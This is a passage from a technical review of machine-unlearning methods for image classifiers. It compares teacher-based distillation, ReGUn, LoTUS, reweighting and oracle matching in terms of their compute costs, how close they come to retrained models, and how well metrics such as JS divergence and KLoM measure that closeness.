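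However, examples closer to the forget set did not always work better. When Cong and colleagues drew the 40 examples from a pool of 500 candidates instead of 200, the average similarity to the forget set rose from 0.70 to 0.79, but the score fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Their assistants are not teachers, so the numbers do not transfer to image classifiers. But the result suggests that how well a method works can depend heavily on how researchers define the neighbourhood.

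### When to stop training

Dolgova and Stich stopped training the teacher at accuracy thresholds from 30% to 99% on its training images, rather than after a set number of epochs, and trained a student with each teacher. The students' accuracies were largely stable across the range, and their accuracy on couches levelled off quickly. The teacher's own accuracy on the forgotten couches kept moving closer to the retrained model's as the threshold rose, but reaching the higher thresholds took many more epochs.

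This is the best available answer to the question Chundawat and colleagues left open, and it suggests that a moderately trained teacher is enough. The choice of training images affected the student's forget accuracy much more than the length of the teacher's training did.

The result is less general than it looks because the paper does not compare the students' probabilities with the retrained model's. A teacher stopped at 30% is probably much less confident than one stopped at 99%, so their students could give most images the same top class but different probabilities.

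The teacher also differs from the one Chundawat and colleagues used. A network that classifies 99% of its 1,000 training images correctly has trained thoroughly on very little data, whereas their sub-class teacher made a single pass over about 25,000 images, most of them unrelated to the forget set. Training accuracy is also hard to compare between the 1,000 neighbours and a random half of the retain set. If a quarter of the neighbours are couches, a network that always answers "couch" reaches 25%, so a threshold of 30% might require little learning. On the random half, with its 20 groups of equal or nearly equal size, 30% would be well above the 5% expected from guessing.

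The length of the unlearning stage also mattered little. The student's accuracies on couches approached the retrained model's within a few epochs and then stayed fairly steady. Tarun and colleagues saw a similar plateau with their 5-epoch blindspot teacher, but not with their 2-epoch one. Both results fit the idea that a student can safely keep copying a teacher whose targets are already close to the retrained model's predictions.

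### Teacher size and the original model's features

A teacher can be smaller than the model it helps to change. Dolgova and Stich trained four kinds of network on the same neighbours.

| Teacher | Teacher: forgotten couches | Student: forgotten couches | Student: unseen couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 43.2% | 54.4% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-8 | 47.9% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-56, same design as the original | 42.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
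| Small network on the original model's embeddings | 98.5% | 99.4% | 65.2% |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | – | 47.4% | 49.6% |

The first three teachers learned directly from the images. Their students differed by about one point on forgotten couches and five on unseen ones, with standard deviations of three to eight points. Larger teachers brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because 1,000 images are too few for a large network to use its capacity.

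The fourth teacher received the original model's embeddings instead of the images. It also trained only on retained examples, yet it classified nearly all of the forgotten couches correctly, and so did its student. The original model had trained on those couches and learned to give them embeddings like those of other couches. The teacher only had to learn which region of embeddings corresponded to couches, and the forgotten couches' embeddings were already in that region.

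Leaving the forget set out of the teacher's own training is therefore not enough if part of the teacher comes from a model that trained on it. A teacher that starts as a copy of the original model and trains briefly on retained data would probably have the same problem. Starting from a network pretrained on a separate collection avoids this problem, provided that the collection does not contain the forgotten images and the retrained model starts from the same network.

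Local Teacher Distillation uses the original model's embeddings to select neighbours. This affects which retained images the teacher trains on, but the teacher learns its own features from those images.

### Forget sets with several kinds of image

All of these experiments deleted part of a single class, so the forgotten images were fairly alike and shared one neighbourhood. Other images of the class stayed in the retain set. If a whole sub-class such as rockets were deleted, the teacher would have only other vehicles to learn from. Dolgova and Stich did not test this case.

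Averaging the embeddings makes less sense when a forget set mixes dissimilar images, such as couches and sharks, because the average may not be close to either. Dolgova and Stich suggest finding neighbours for each forgotten image separately, or sorting the forget set into clusters and perhaps training a teacher for each. They report no results for either approach.

A large random forget set would also make the teacher's training data much less local. In Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, taking one neighbour for each of the 5,000 forgotten images gave 4,575 different images, or 13% of the retain set. Taking several neighbours per image could cover much of the retain set, and a small teacher would have to learn all ten classes instead of a few similar ones.

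## The compute cost of training a teacher

Training a teacher uses up some of the computation that unlearning saves over retraining. The share it uses depends on the size of the teacher, the number of images it trains on, the number of passes through them, and how long retraining would have taken.

### Counting forward and backward passes

A network makes a prediction in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. At almost every layer, the backward pass calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's weights and with respect to its input. The second slope is used to continue the backward pass through the layer before it. Each calculation is about as large as the layer's forward calculation. According to the research group Epoch AI, the backward pass almost always takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass in deep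 convolutional networks with large batches. In other settings, the ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1:1 to 3:1.

If a forward pass on one image takes 1 unit of compute, a full training step on that image takes about 3. The table applies this ratio to the sub-class experiments of Chundawat and colleagues on CIFARSuper20, where the retain set has 49,500 images and the forget set has 500.

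| Stage | Images processed | Units | Share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: 5 epochs on the retain set | 247,500 | 742,500 | 100% |
| Training the teacher: 1 epoch on half of the retain set | 24,750 | 74,250 | 10.0% |
| Updating the student: 1 epoch on the forget set and 30% of the retain set | 15,350 | 46,050 | 6.2% |
| Forward passes of the two teachers during unlearning | 2 × 15,350 | 30,700 | 4.1% |

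Unlearning with a random teacher takes 10.3% of the compute needed for retraining. Using a teacher partially trained for one epoch raises this to 20.3%, which reduces the saving from roughly tenfold to fivefold.

The last row assumes that both teachers process every image. The loss uses only one teacher's output for each image, but batches mix retained and forgotten images, and Mirlach and colleagues count two teacher passes per batch in their cost formula for the method. Sending each image only to the teacher whose output is used would reduce the totals to 8.3% and 18.3%.

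Training the teacher and retraining use the same kind of step, so the 2:1 ratio does not affect the teacher's 10%. The length of retraining does. Five epochs is very short, and was enough only because the networks were pretrained. The same teacher would take 1% of the compute needed to retrain for 50 epochs, and 0.25% of that needed for 200. However, a one-epoch teacher may also be a poorer guide to a model trained for 200 epochs than to one trained for five.

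### The reported speed-ups

Chundawat and colleagues report that unlearning with a random teacher is about 70 times faster than retraining, and that a "proxy model based setup" is about 20 times faster. The two methods therefore take about 1.4% and 5% of the retraining time, so the proxy setup takes about three and a half times as long as the random teacher.

The paper does not define the proxy model or give its size, data or number of epochs. The proxy appears to be a partially trained teacher, since the paper's next sentences discuss the computation that partial training requires. The paper describes partial training as trading computation for closeness to the retrained model.

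Neither speed-up can describe the CIFARSuper20 experiments, because the student's updates alone took 6% as much compute as retraining there. According to the appendix, the timings come from removing a whole class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet18. In that test the retain set had 45,000 images and the forget set 5,000, so unlearning processed 18,500 images at 5 units each, or 92,500 units. One epoch of retraining takes 135,000 units. A 70-fold speed-up would then mean that retraining ran for about 48 epochs, but the paper does not report the number of epochs.

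The same arithmetic can be used to check roughly whether the proxy model was a partially trained teacher. The CIFAR-10 teacher trained for two epochs on half of the retain set, which takes as much compute as one epoch of retraining. Adding that to the unlearning run gives 227,500 units and a speed-up of about 28. The reported speed-up of 20 would fit a teacher that trained for between three and four epochs on half of the data, or the two-epoch teacher with some extra time for loading data and starting a second training run. The proxy model was therefore plausibly a teacher partially trained with about this much compute.

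The proxy version's extra time may also have removed most or all of the method's speed advantage over Amnesiac learning. The random-teacher version was more than twice as fast as Amnesiac learning, which was therefore at most about 35 times faster than retraining. The class-removal method UNSIR was faster than the random-teacher version.

### Measured times for Local Teacher Distillation

Dolgova and Stich timed every method on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The times below are for deleting half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. Retraining ran for 200 epochs, and each of the other methods listed ran for 20.

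| Method | Time (seconds) | Share of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1,558.9 | 100% |
| Random labels | 154.4 | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 158.6 | 10.2% |
| Targets from neighbours' labels, with no teacher | 185.8 | 11.9% |
| Local Teacher Distillation, ResNet-8 teacher | 226.5 | 14.5% |
| Local Teacher Distillation, ResNet-56 teacher | 361.6 | 23.2% |

The cost model predicts that 20 epochs on nearly the same data will take a tenth as long as 200, and random labels and fine-tuning both come very close to that. Local Teacher Distillation takes 72 seconds longer than random labels but is still about seven times faster than retraining. With a teacher the same size as the original model, it is only about four times faster than retraining, and accuracy does not measurably improve.

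The version that takes its targets from neighbours' labels skips the teacher but still searches for similar images. Subtracting its running time from those of the versions with a teacher suggests that the small teacher accounts for about 41 seconds and the full-size teacher for about 176. These are rough estimates, since the time for retraining varied by about 10% between the paper's experiments.

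Finding the neighbours takes little compute in principle. It requires one forward pass over all the training images, which uses less than 0.2% of the operations in retraining, and one similarity calculation per image.

The reported times cover a single run with settings already chosen. To choose them, Dolgova and Stich tuned the learning rate and the weight of the forgotten images, and trained teachers on many numbers of neighbours. Seven full trial runs would take slightly longer than retraining, so a developer saves time only if settings carry over from earlier requests or if a few trials are enough.

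### Why fewer images or a smaller network can save more than fewer epochs

The compute needed to train a teacher is the compute for a training step on one image, multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs. Halving any of these halves the total, but some can be reduced further than others. Chundawat and colleagues trained their sub-class teacher for only one epoch, so to use less compute they would have had to train it on fewer images.

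Using 1,000 neighbours instead of half of the retain set cuts the number of images a further 25-fold. A ResNet-8 also has a seventh as many layers as a ResNet-56, so a pass through it should take very roughly a seventh as much compute. Training the small teacher for 100 epochs on 1,000 images would then take as much compute as about 43,000 single-image forward passes through the larger network. That is less than the roughly 74,000 needed to train a full-size teacher for one epoch on half of the retain set.

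Fewer epochs would also give the teacher less chance to learn from its images. The neighbour-based teacher can train for many epochs because its dataset is small and relevant.

Very small training runs save less time than these counts suggest. Retraining the ResNet-56 took 7.8 seconds per epoch. At that speed, 176 seconds would be enough for more than 1,100 passes through 1,000 images, and the teacher probably needed far fewer. Much of the time may have gone to fixed overhead, such as restarting the data-loading processes at each epoch and checking whether the teacher had reached its target accuracy.

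Stopping the teacher's training earlier would still save some compute. The students' results hardly depended on the teacher's accuracy threshold, so training it to 99% may have been unnecessary.

### Repeated deletion requests

The compute used to train a teacher would matter little if one teacher could serve many deletion requests. A random teacher can be reused indefinitely because it has never trained on anyone's data, but a partially trained teacher can be reused only until someone asks for the deletion of an example it trained on. Its prediction for that example is not that of an uninformed model, and the developer must now remove personal data from the teacher too.

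Suppose that the teacher trained on a random half of the data and that deletion requests arrive for random records. Each record has a one-in-two chance of being in the teacher's half, so the chance that k deletions include at least one of the teacher's records is about

1 − 2^(−k).

If a teacher is trained on a fraction f of the data, the chance that at least one of k random deletions falls in its training set is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 50%, this chance is 50% after one deletion, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. With f = 2%, the share used in Local Teacher Distillation, it is 18% after ten deletions and passes 50% at the 35th.

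That advantage is of little use if the teacher was trained on the neighbours of one forget set. A teacher trained on couches and chairs makes no useful predictions for sharks, so a request to forget a shark needs a new teacher. The existing teacher suits a request to forget another couch, but that couch is much more likely than a random image to be in its training data.

Partially trained teachers are harder to reuse when each request removes a whole category. Chundawat and colleagues had a model forget rockets, then mushrooms, then lamps, and they report hardly any loss of performance. A teacher trained on half of the retain set for the first request would almost certainly have been trained on about 250 mushroom images, so the second request would need a new teacher. In the CIFARSuper20 cost model, the three requests together would take about 61% of the compute of one retraining if the teachers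 were partially trained, and 31% if the teacher were random.

A developer could also collect several requests and retrain once for all of them. Handling five requests separately, with a newly trained teacher for each, would take slightly more compute than one retraining. With a random teacher, the developer could handle nine requests before using as much compute as one retraining. The obligation to erase data without undue delay limits how long a developer can wait, but batching requests makes teacher training harder to justify when retraining is as short as five epochs.

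Another option is to train several teachers on separate blocks of data, as Bourtoule and colleagues did with whole models. Training ten teachers for one epoch, each on a different 5% of the data, would take as much compute as training one teacher for one epoch on half the data. After ten random deletions, about six of the ten would still be usable on average. But each would have seen only a tenth as much data as the single teacher, and a request to delete a whole category would probably affect all ten.

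### Spending the same compute on fine-tuning

A partially trained teacher has to do better than other uses of the same computation. In the CIFARSuper20 tests, the 74,250 units used to train the teacher would have been enough for roughly one more pass of unlearning with the random teacher, or for fine-tuning the student on half of the retain set. Another pass might have moved the student further from the retrained model, as longer unlearning did on the activity data. Fine-tuning might have produced some of the small gain in retained accuracy seen in the mushroom test when the partially trained teacher replaced the random one. Chundawat and colleagues did not run either control, so the partially trained version in their comparison used about twice as much computation as the random one.

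Dolgova and Stich's comparison is closer to a fair test. Fine-tuning alone for the same 20 epochs left accuracy on the forgotten couches at 79%, 32 points above the retrained model's, while Local Teacher Distillation left it 6 points above. Local Teacher Distillation took 68 seconds longer, enough time for about nine more epochs of fine-tuning. Dolgova and Stich did not test whether those epochs would have helped, but to match the teacher's result, the extra epochs would have had to reduce the gap from 32 points to 6.

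*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to forget a random set of images took 2.51 minutes, compared with 82.15 for retraining. The fine-tuned model misclassified 0.18% of the forgotten images, while the retrained model misclassified 5.80%. Fine-tuning was fast largely because it changed the model so little. Training on the retained data does not push the model to become less confident about the forgotten images.

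A random teacher does not always beat fine-tuning. Mirlach and colleagues gave both methods the same budget of updates and averaged each resulting model's distance from the retrained model over three accuracies and a membership attack.

| Network and share of data forgotten | Fine-tuning: average gap (points) | Random teacher: average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
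| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 10% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 5.7 | 6.7 |

The random teacher did better on CIFAR-10 when the forget set was small, and fine-tuning did slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet. There, fine-tuning left the membership attack's AUC at 61% to 62%, so the model was still too confident about the forgotten images, whereas the random teacher erred in the other direction and pushed the AUC far below 50%. At the same batch size, an update with the random teacher also takes more computation, 5 units per image instead of 3, because both teachers need a forward pass.

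*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses a stricter protocol for language models. It measures computation in "Complexity Units", each equal to the gradient computation for one epoch on the forget set, and allows every method at most ten. For a forget set of 500 images, ten units would cover 5,000 training steps on single images. The CIFARSuper20 teacher used 24,750 steps before unlearning began, almost five times that limit. Within the limit, a full-size teacher could make two passes through 1,000 neighbours and leave 3,000 steps for the student, and a smaller teacher would leave more.

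## Targets that need no extra teacher training

The original model has learned how the classes relate to one another, so it may be able to supply targets itself. However, it was trained on the forgotten images and retains information about them. Researchers have tried to address this by querying the model on images outside its training data, flattening its predictions for the forgotten images, and removing the forgotten class from those predictions.

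### Reference-Guided Unlearning

Mirlach and colleagues start from the idea that a model should treat a forgotten image as it treats an unseen one. Their method, Reference-Guided Unlearning (ReGUn), needs a held-out set of labelled images that the model never trained on. Each update has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of forgotten images and a batch of retained images.
2. Count the forgotten images in each class, and draw held-out images in the same numbers.
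3. Run the held-out images through the original model, whose weights stay frozen, and average its predictions.
4. Train the student to output that average for every forgotten image and the true label for every retained image.

With n held-out images in the batch, the target is

q = (1/n) Σ original(x),

where the sum runs over those images. The loss is

L = λ_f · mean KL(q || student) + λ_r · mean CE(true label, student),

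where the first mean covers the forgotten images and the second the retained ones, and the two λs set their weights. The extra computation is one forward pass on the held-out batch, which a developer can avoid by storing the predictions beforehand. The method does use up data, since the held-out set in these experiments took 9% of the original training images.

All the forgotten images in a batch share one target. Suppose a batch contains two cats, a dog and a truck. The average prediction for similar held-out images might be 0.48 cat, 0.27 dog and 0.25 truck. The student then learns to output those probabilities for all four images, including the truck.

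Averaging predictions over a larger batch makes the target almost uniform. If 128 forgotten images are drawn at random from CIFAR-10's ten classes, each class makes up about 10% of the batch, give or take three percentage points. A fairly accurate model's average prediction will be close to that mix, which is only about 0.01 nats from a uniform distribution. Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform one, but the two hardly differ in this test. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an image's own class would get only about 1% of the target's probability.

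The method nevertheless came much closer to retraining on Tiny-ImageNet than the random teacher did.

| Share of Tiny-ImageNet forgotten (Swin-T) | Attack AUC: ReGUn / random teacher | Test accuracy: retrained / ReGUn / random teacher | Average gap in points: ReGUn / random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% / 25% | 61% / 52% / 61% | 5.8 / 6.8 |
| 10% | 50% / 28% | 59% / 53% / 56% | 3.1 / 7.0 |
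| 50% | 48% / 38% | 48% / 46% / 51% | 1.4 / 6.7 |

ReGUn removed most of the random teacher's overshoot, but it also lowered test accuracy, by nine points when the forget set was 1% of the data. ReGUn's average gaps on CIFAR-10 were 1.2, 2.0 and 1.5 points, compared with 1.9, 2.4 and 2.4 for the random teacher.

The target probably does not explain the improvement, because both methods push forgotten images towards nearly even predictions. ReGUn also trains on the true labels of retained images, and the researchers tuned how much weight the forgotten images received. A run with an exactly even target would have separated these effects, but they did not report one.

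### A retrained model as the teacher

Mirlach and colleagues also replaced the frozen original with other teachers, including a fully retrained model. A developer would never have that model, but testing it shows how much a better teacher could help. The table gives average gaps to retraining, in percentage points, when the forget set was 1%, 10% and 50% of the data.

| Teacher queried on the held-out images | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet |
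|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.70 / 2.02 / 1.54 | 5.76 / 3.00 / 1.36 |
| Frozen original | 1.49 / 1.99 / 1.64 | 4.68 / 3.00 / 1.34 |
| Student itself, as it changes | 1.47 / 2.28 / 1.74 | 4.75 / 3.23 / 1.79 |

The retrained teacher was not consistently better than the frozen original. On CIFAR-10 the two differed by at most 0.21 points, and in that case the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.65 and 0.81. The largest difference was about one point on Tiny-ImageNet, where the original did better. All the teachers used the same learning rate and loss weights, so separate tuning might have changed some of the rankings.

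This is weak evidence about teacher quality. When a batch mixes many classes, any reasonably accurate teacher's average will be close to the mix of classes, so the test could hardly detect differences in quality. The number of held-out images also made little difference. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data forgotten, the average gap was 1.73 points with 0.1% of the held-out set (roughly five images) and 1.86 with all of it. Tiny-ImageNet needed more, but 1% of its held-out set, about 90 images for 200 classes, was usually enough.

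More importantly, no teacher in this comparison made predictions for the forgotten images. A retrained model's predictions for those images would be the ideal targets by definition. The experiment therefore does not test a partially trained teacher in the role Chundawat and colleagues gave it, so its result does not mean that training such a teacher is pointless.

### What averaging does to the disagreement between teachers

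To explain why the retrained teacher did not help, Mirlach and colleagues measured the JS divergence between its predictions and the original model's, first on individual images and then on batch averages. The values for individual images below are approximate and derived from the averages and ratios in the paper.

| Network, dataset and share forgotten | JS per forgotten image (nats) | JS per held-out image (nats) | JS between batch averages (nats) |
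|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 50% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0011 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.0069 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.0076 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.0158 |

Averaging cancelled out most of the disagreement on held-out images, leaving only 2.6% to 11.5%. Suppose the original model gives two dog photographs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "dog" and the retrained model gives them 0.5 and 0.9, with "cat" taking the remainder. The models are 0.10 nats apart on each photograph, but both average 0.7 across the two photographs. In every setting, swapping the teacher changed the target less than drawing a different batch of held-out images did.

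The values for individual images also give two baselines missing from Chundawat and colleagues' results. With 1% forgotten, the original model was about 0.04 nats from the retrained one on CIFAR-10 before unlearning, and 0.29 on Tiny-ImageNet. The divergence on held-out images gives a rough estimate of the second baseline, the distance between two retrained models. The original and retrained models shared almost all of their training data, so most of their disagreement on held-out images presumably came from chance. Two retrained models should disagree about as much on randomly chosen forgotten images, which neither has seen. That would be about 0.02 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on Tiny-ImageNet.

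On CIFAR-10, an unchanged original model would be within about 0.02 nats of the best achievable result. A JS divergence of 0.04 could mean that unlearning had no effect. These figures do not apply directly to rockets or mushrooms, which are sub-classes rather than random samples. The scale of Chundawat and colleagues' values is also uncertain.

### Removing a whole class

The retrained teacher did help when the forget set was an entire class. Mirlach and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and on Tiny-ImageNet they removed groups of 20 related classes, such as clothing and personal equipment. In these experiments, they drew the held-out images at random from all classes.

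| Forget set | Student's forget accuracy: retrained teacher / frozen original | Average gap in points: retrained teacher / frozen original |
|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 0% / 3.4% | 0.79 / 1.73 |
| 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet | 0.02% / 1.4% | 4.42 / 4.72 |
| Half of one CIFAR-10 class | 92.9% / 94.3% | 2.40 / 2.47 |
| Half of 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes | 57.6% / 56.9% | 5.32 / 5.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the original model still recognises the removed class, so its average prediction gives that class about 10% of the probability, while the retrained model gives it almost none. When Chundawat and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class, their partially trained teacher had a similar advantage over a random one.

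The retrained teacher's advantage over the frozen original was less clear on Tiny-ImageNet. When the average included a simpler, loss-based membership attack, the frozen original's gap was smaller than the retrained teacher's, at 5.5 points compared with 6.4. When only half of a class was removed, the two teachers performed about equally well, because both had trained on examples of every class.

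### LoTUS: flattening the original model's predictions

LoTUS, the method that Spartalis and colleagues introduced together with their retrain-free JS measure, queries the original model on the forgotten images themselves. It then flattens the answers to remove the extra confidence that comes from memorisation. The target probability for class i is

pᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where sᵢ is the original model's raw score for the class, gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the prediction, and one below 1 sharpens it. LoTUS resets the temperature at every epoch:

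τ = exp(α · (student's accuracy on the forget set − original model's accuracy on unseen images)).

Spartalis and colleagues set α to 2. If the student classifies every image in the forget set correctly and the original model classifies 60% of unseen images correctly, τ is e^0.8, or about 2.2. Without the noise, a prediction of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 becomes roughly 0.59, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.13. As the student's accuracy on the forget set falls towards 60%, the flattening weakens, and below 60% the targets become sharper than the original predictions. This feedback protects against overshoot, which the two-teacher method can only limit by stopping early.

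Flattening never changes which class ranks first, but the noise can. If the original model gives the top class a probability of 0.90, another class ranks first in 10% of draws, whatever the temperature. When the model gives a training image's original label a probability near 1, that label will therefore almost always rank first in the target.

The results for ResNet18 reflect this. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data, except for MUFAC, a dataset of faces, where it was 16%.

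| Dataset | Forget accuracy: retrained / LoTUS | Retain accuracy: retrained / LoTUS / random teacher | Average gap in points: LoTUS / random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% / 99% | 99% / 99% / 71% | 3.5 / 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57% / 81% | 94% / 92% / 28% | 12.0 / 36.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58% / 91% | 100% / 93% / 55% | 16.8 / 28.5 |
| MUFAC | 47% / 86% | 89% / 85% / 76% | 12.5 / 10.3 |

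LoTUS had a much smaller average gap than the random teacher on three of the four datasets, but it left forget accuracy 8 to 39 points above the retrained model's. Spartalis and colleagues argue that this does not indicate poor unlearning, because LoTUS also had the lowest JS divergence. In their view, the model has simply stayed useful on forgotten images. If retraining is the standard, though, the model should have lost more accuracy on the forgotten faces, since it classified 86% of them correctly, compared with 47% for the retrained model.

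The random teacher's results in this table are also unusually bad. Its student classified only 28% of retained CIFAR-100 images correctly, whereas Mirlach and colleagues' student reached 99% on the same dataset with the same kind of network. Spartalis and colleagues used the settings from the original papers for the competing methods, while Mirlach and colleagues tuned theirs, so part of LoTUS's lead probably comes from poorly suited settings.

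With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, LoTUS took 7 minutes, compared with 112 for retraining, and its average gap was 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, AI-generated images worked about as well as real held-out images for setting the temperature. On ImageNet, LoTUS lowered the accuracy of a membership attack from 71% to 61% without reducing accuracy on retained images, but without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear whether 61% is the right level.

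*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lowers the model's confidence on forgotten images without soft targets. For each forgotten image, it searches for the smallest alteration that makes the original model misclassify it, then fine-tunes the model on the altered image with that wrong label. The original and altered images look almost identical but have different labels, so the model becomes less sure of both. Because the alteration is tiny, the change in the model's predictions stays close to the forgotten image. In Mirlach and colleagues' tests, AMUN came closer to retraining than ReGUn in one of six settings, with 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten.

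### Reweighting the remaining classes

Flattening a model's predictions does not reproduce the effect of retraining when a whole class must be removed. A model retrained without car images classifies most cars as trucks, while a flattened prediction still ranks "car" first until it becomes completely even. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) examines how a retrained model classifies images of the removed class, which earlier work had largely overlooked. It uses that behaviour to build a class-level membership attack that exposes weaknesses in existing class-removal methods, then proposes an unlearning strategy to correct them.

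The simplest way to reweight a prediction is to set the removed class to zero and scale up the others. If the original model gives class i a probability of pᵢ and the removed class p_f, the new target is

pᵢ / (1 − p_f) for every remaining class.

The table applies this to an invented photograph of a car. A retrained model gives it 0.80 for "truck", 0.15 for "ship" and 0.05 for "cat".

| Target | Car | Truck | Ship | Cat | JS to retrained model (nats) |
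|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.61 |
| Original, flattened (τ = 2, no noise) | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Original, reweighted | 0 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Reweighted from 0.96 / 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Reweighting can bring the target very close to retraining with almost no extra computation, but how close depends on how the original model divides the last 4% of its probability. In the final row, ships get the largest share of that 4%, and the target is only slightly better than an evenly split one.

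The remainder may be unreliable. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram found that ordinary training teaches the original model to separate cars from trucks. That might have lowered the truck probability it gives to cars, which reweighting needs. A teacher trained without cars never learns that separation, so it could give a better estimate of how truck-like a car looks. But it must be able to recognise trucks, and a few dozen updates may not be enough for that.

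Spartalis and colleagues also adapted LoTUS to remove whole classes, in tests they describe as less extensive than their main ones. For the pizza class in Tiny-ImageNet, LoTUS had an average gap of 9 points, compared with 31 for the random teacher. For a CIFAR-100 class, the gaps were 12 and 30 points.

### When a trained teacher adds information

If the forget set is a small random sample, the original model's performance on unseen images is a good guide to how a retrained model would perform on the forgotten ones. On Tiny-ImageNet with 1% forgotten, the original model classified 61.2% of test images correctly, and the retrained model classified 61.5% of the forgotten images correctly. A trained teacher could not improve much on this estimate of average accuracy. It could still help with individual images, for example by showing which forgotten dogs a retrained model would mistake for cats,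 but only if it had trained enough to make such predictions reliably.

The original model's test accuracy becomes a less accurate guide to the retrained model's accuracy on forgotten images as the forget set grows. With half of Tiny-ImageNet forgotten, the original model's test accuracy was 61%, but the retrained model classified only 48% of the forgotten images correctly, because it had far less data to learn from. A target based on the original model would therefore be too confident. A briefly trained teacher would probably not be confident enough, since it has had even less training than the retrained model.

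The case for a trained teacher is clearest for sub-classes. Averaging the original model's predictions for unseen rockets would preserve the label "vehicles", which the retrained model gives to only 3% of rockets. LoTUS would stop flattening once the student's accuracy on rockets fell to the original model's accuracy on unseen vehicles. Reweighting could remove "vehicles" from the targets for rockets, but the same step would be wrong for babies, most of whom the retrained model still classifies as people. The original model's outputs don't show whether a sub-class is like rockets or like babies, but a network trained on the retain set, which excludes the sub-class, can show this if it is trained long enough for its predictions to resemble the retrained model's.

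## Whether matching outputs shows that data are forgotten

The best possible teacher is a fully retrained model. Experiments with such a teacher show how close a student can get to a retrained model when its targets are perfect, and what it still keeps from its original weights.

### Fine-tuning towards a retrained model

In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this procedure oracle matching. The student starts as the original model and trains on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's raw class scores and the retrained model's. The retrained model provides the targets for both sets, so there is no competent teacher. Mirlach and colleagues also tried a retrained teacher, but queried it only on held-out images, whereas oracle matching queries it on the forgotten images.

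The tests used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Some forget sets were random, and others were groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. The students closely matched retrained models on forgotten, retained and unseen images, using less than 5% of the compute that full retraining takes. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full training run to do as well on the forget set. The sample of retained images could be as small as 4% of the dataset.

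Using a retrained model's outputs as targets also largely solved the problem of when to stop training. Many unlearning methods raise the model's error on forgotten images without any measure of how high it should go. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images under one such method, SCRUB, and found that the images reached the retrained model's level at different times. Whenever training stopped, some images had passed that level and others had not reached it. Matching the retrained model's outputs rarely caused overshoot, and further training generally helped.

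The same paper uses a linear model to explain why targets for the forget set matter so much. The researchers fitted ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to 100 examples with 400 features each, then removed five examples. Matching the retrained model's outputs on all 100 examples quickly recovered its weights. Matching them on only the 95 retained examples barely moved the weights toward the retrained model's, because less than 0.01% of the necessary change lay in directions those examples could influence.

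### Comparing many models on one example

Georgiev and colleagues measure success with the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. A margin is the amount by which a model's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the others. For each example x, they collect the margins of 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned models, sort each group into a histogram, and calculate

KLoM(x) = KL(retrained margins at x || unlearned margins at x).

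A score of zero means the two histograms are identical. The highest possible score is about 12, because the researchers replace empty bins with a probability of 0.00001 to keep the result finite. They report the 95th percentile as well as the average, because the average can be good even when a minority is badly unlearned.

The JS divergence that Chundawat and colleagues reported compares the class probabilities of one student with those of one retrained model. KLoM instead tests whether the student's margin falls within the range that retraining produces, so it accounts for random variation between retrained models.

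Suppose that every retrained model gives a forgotten photograph a probability of 0.70 for "truck" and 0.30 for "ship", and every unlearned model gives it 0.72 and 0.28. The JS divergence between those predictions is only about 0.0002 nats, but anyone who knew both sets of probabilities could always tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. If the retrained models' probabilities for "truck" instead ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, the same difference of 0.02 would barely help to tell them apart.

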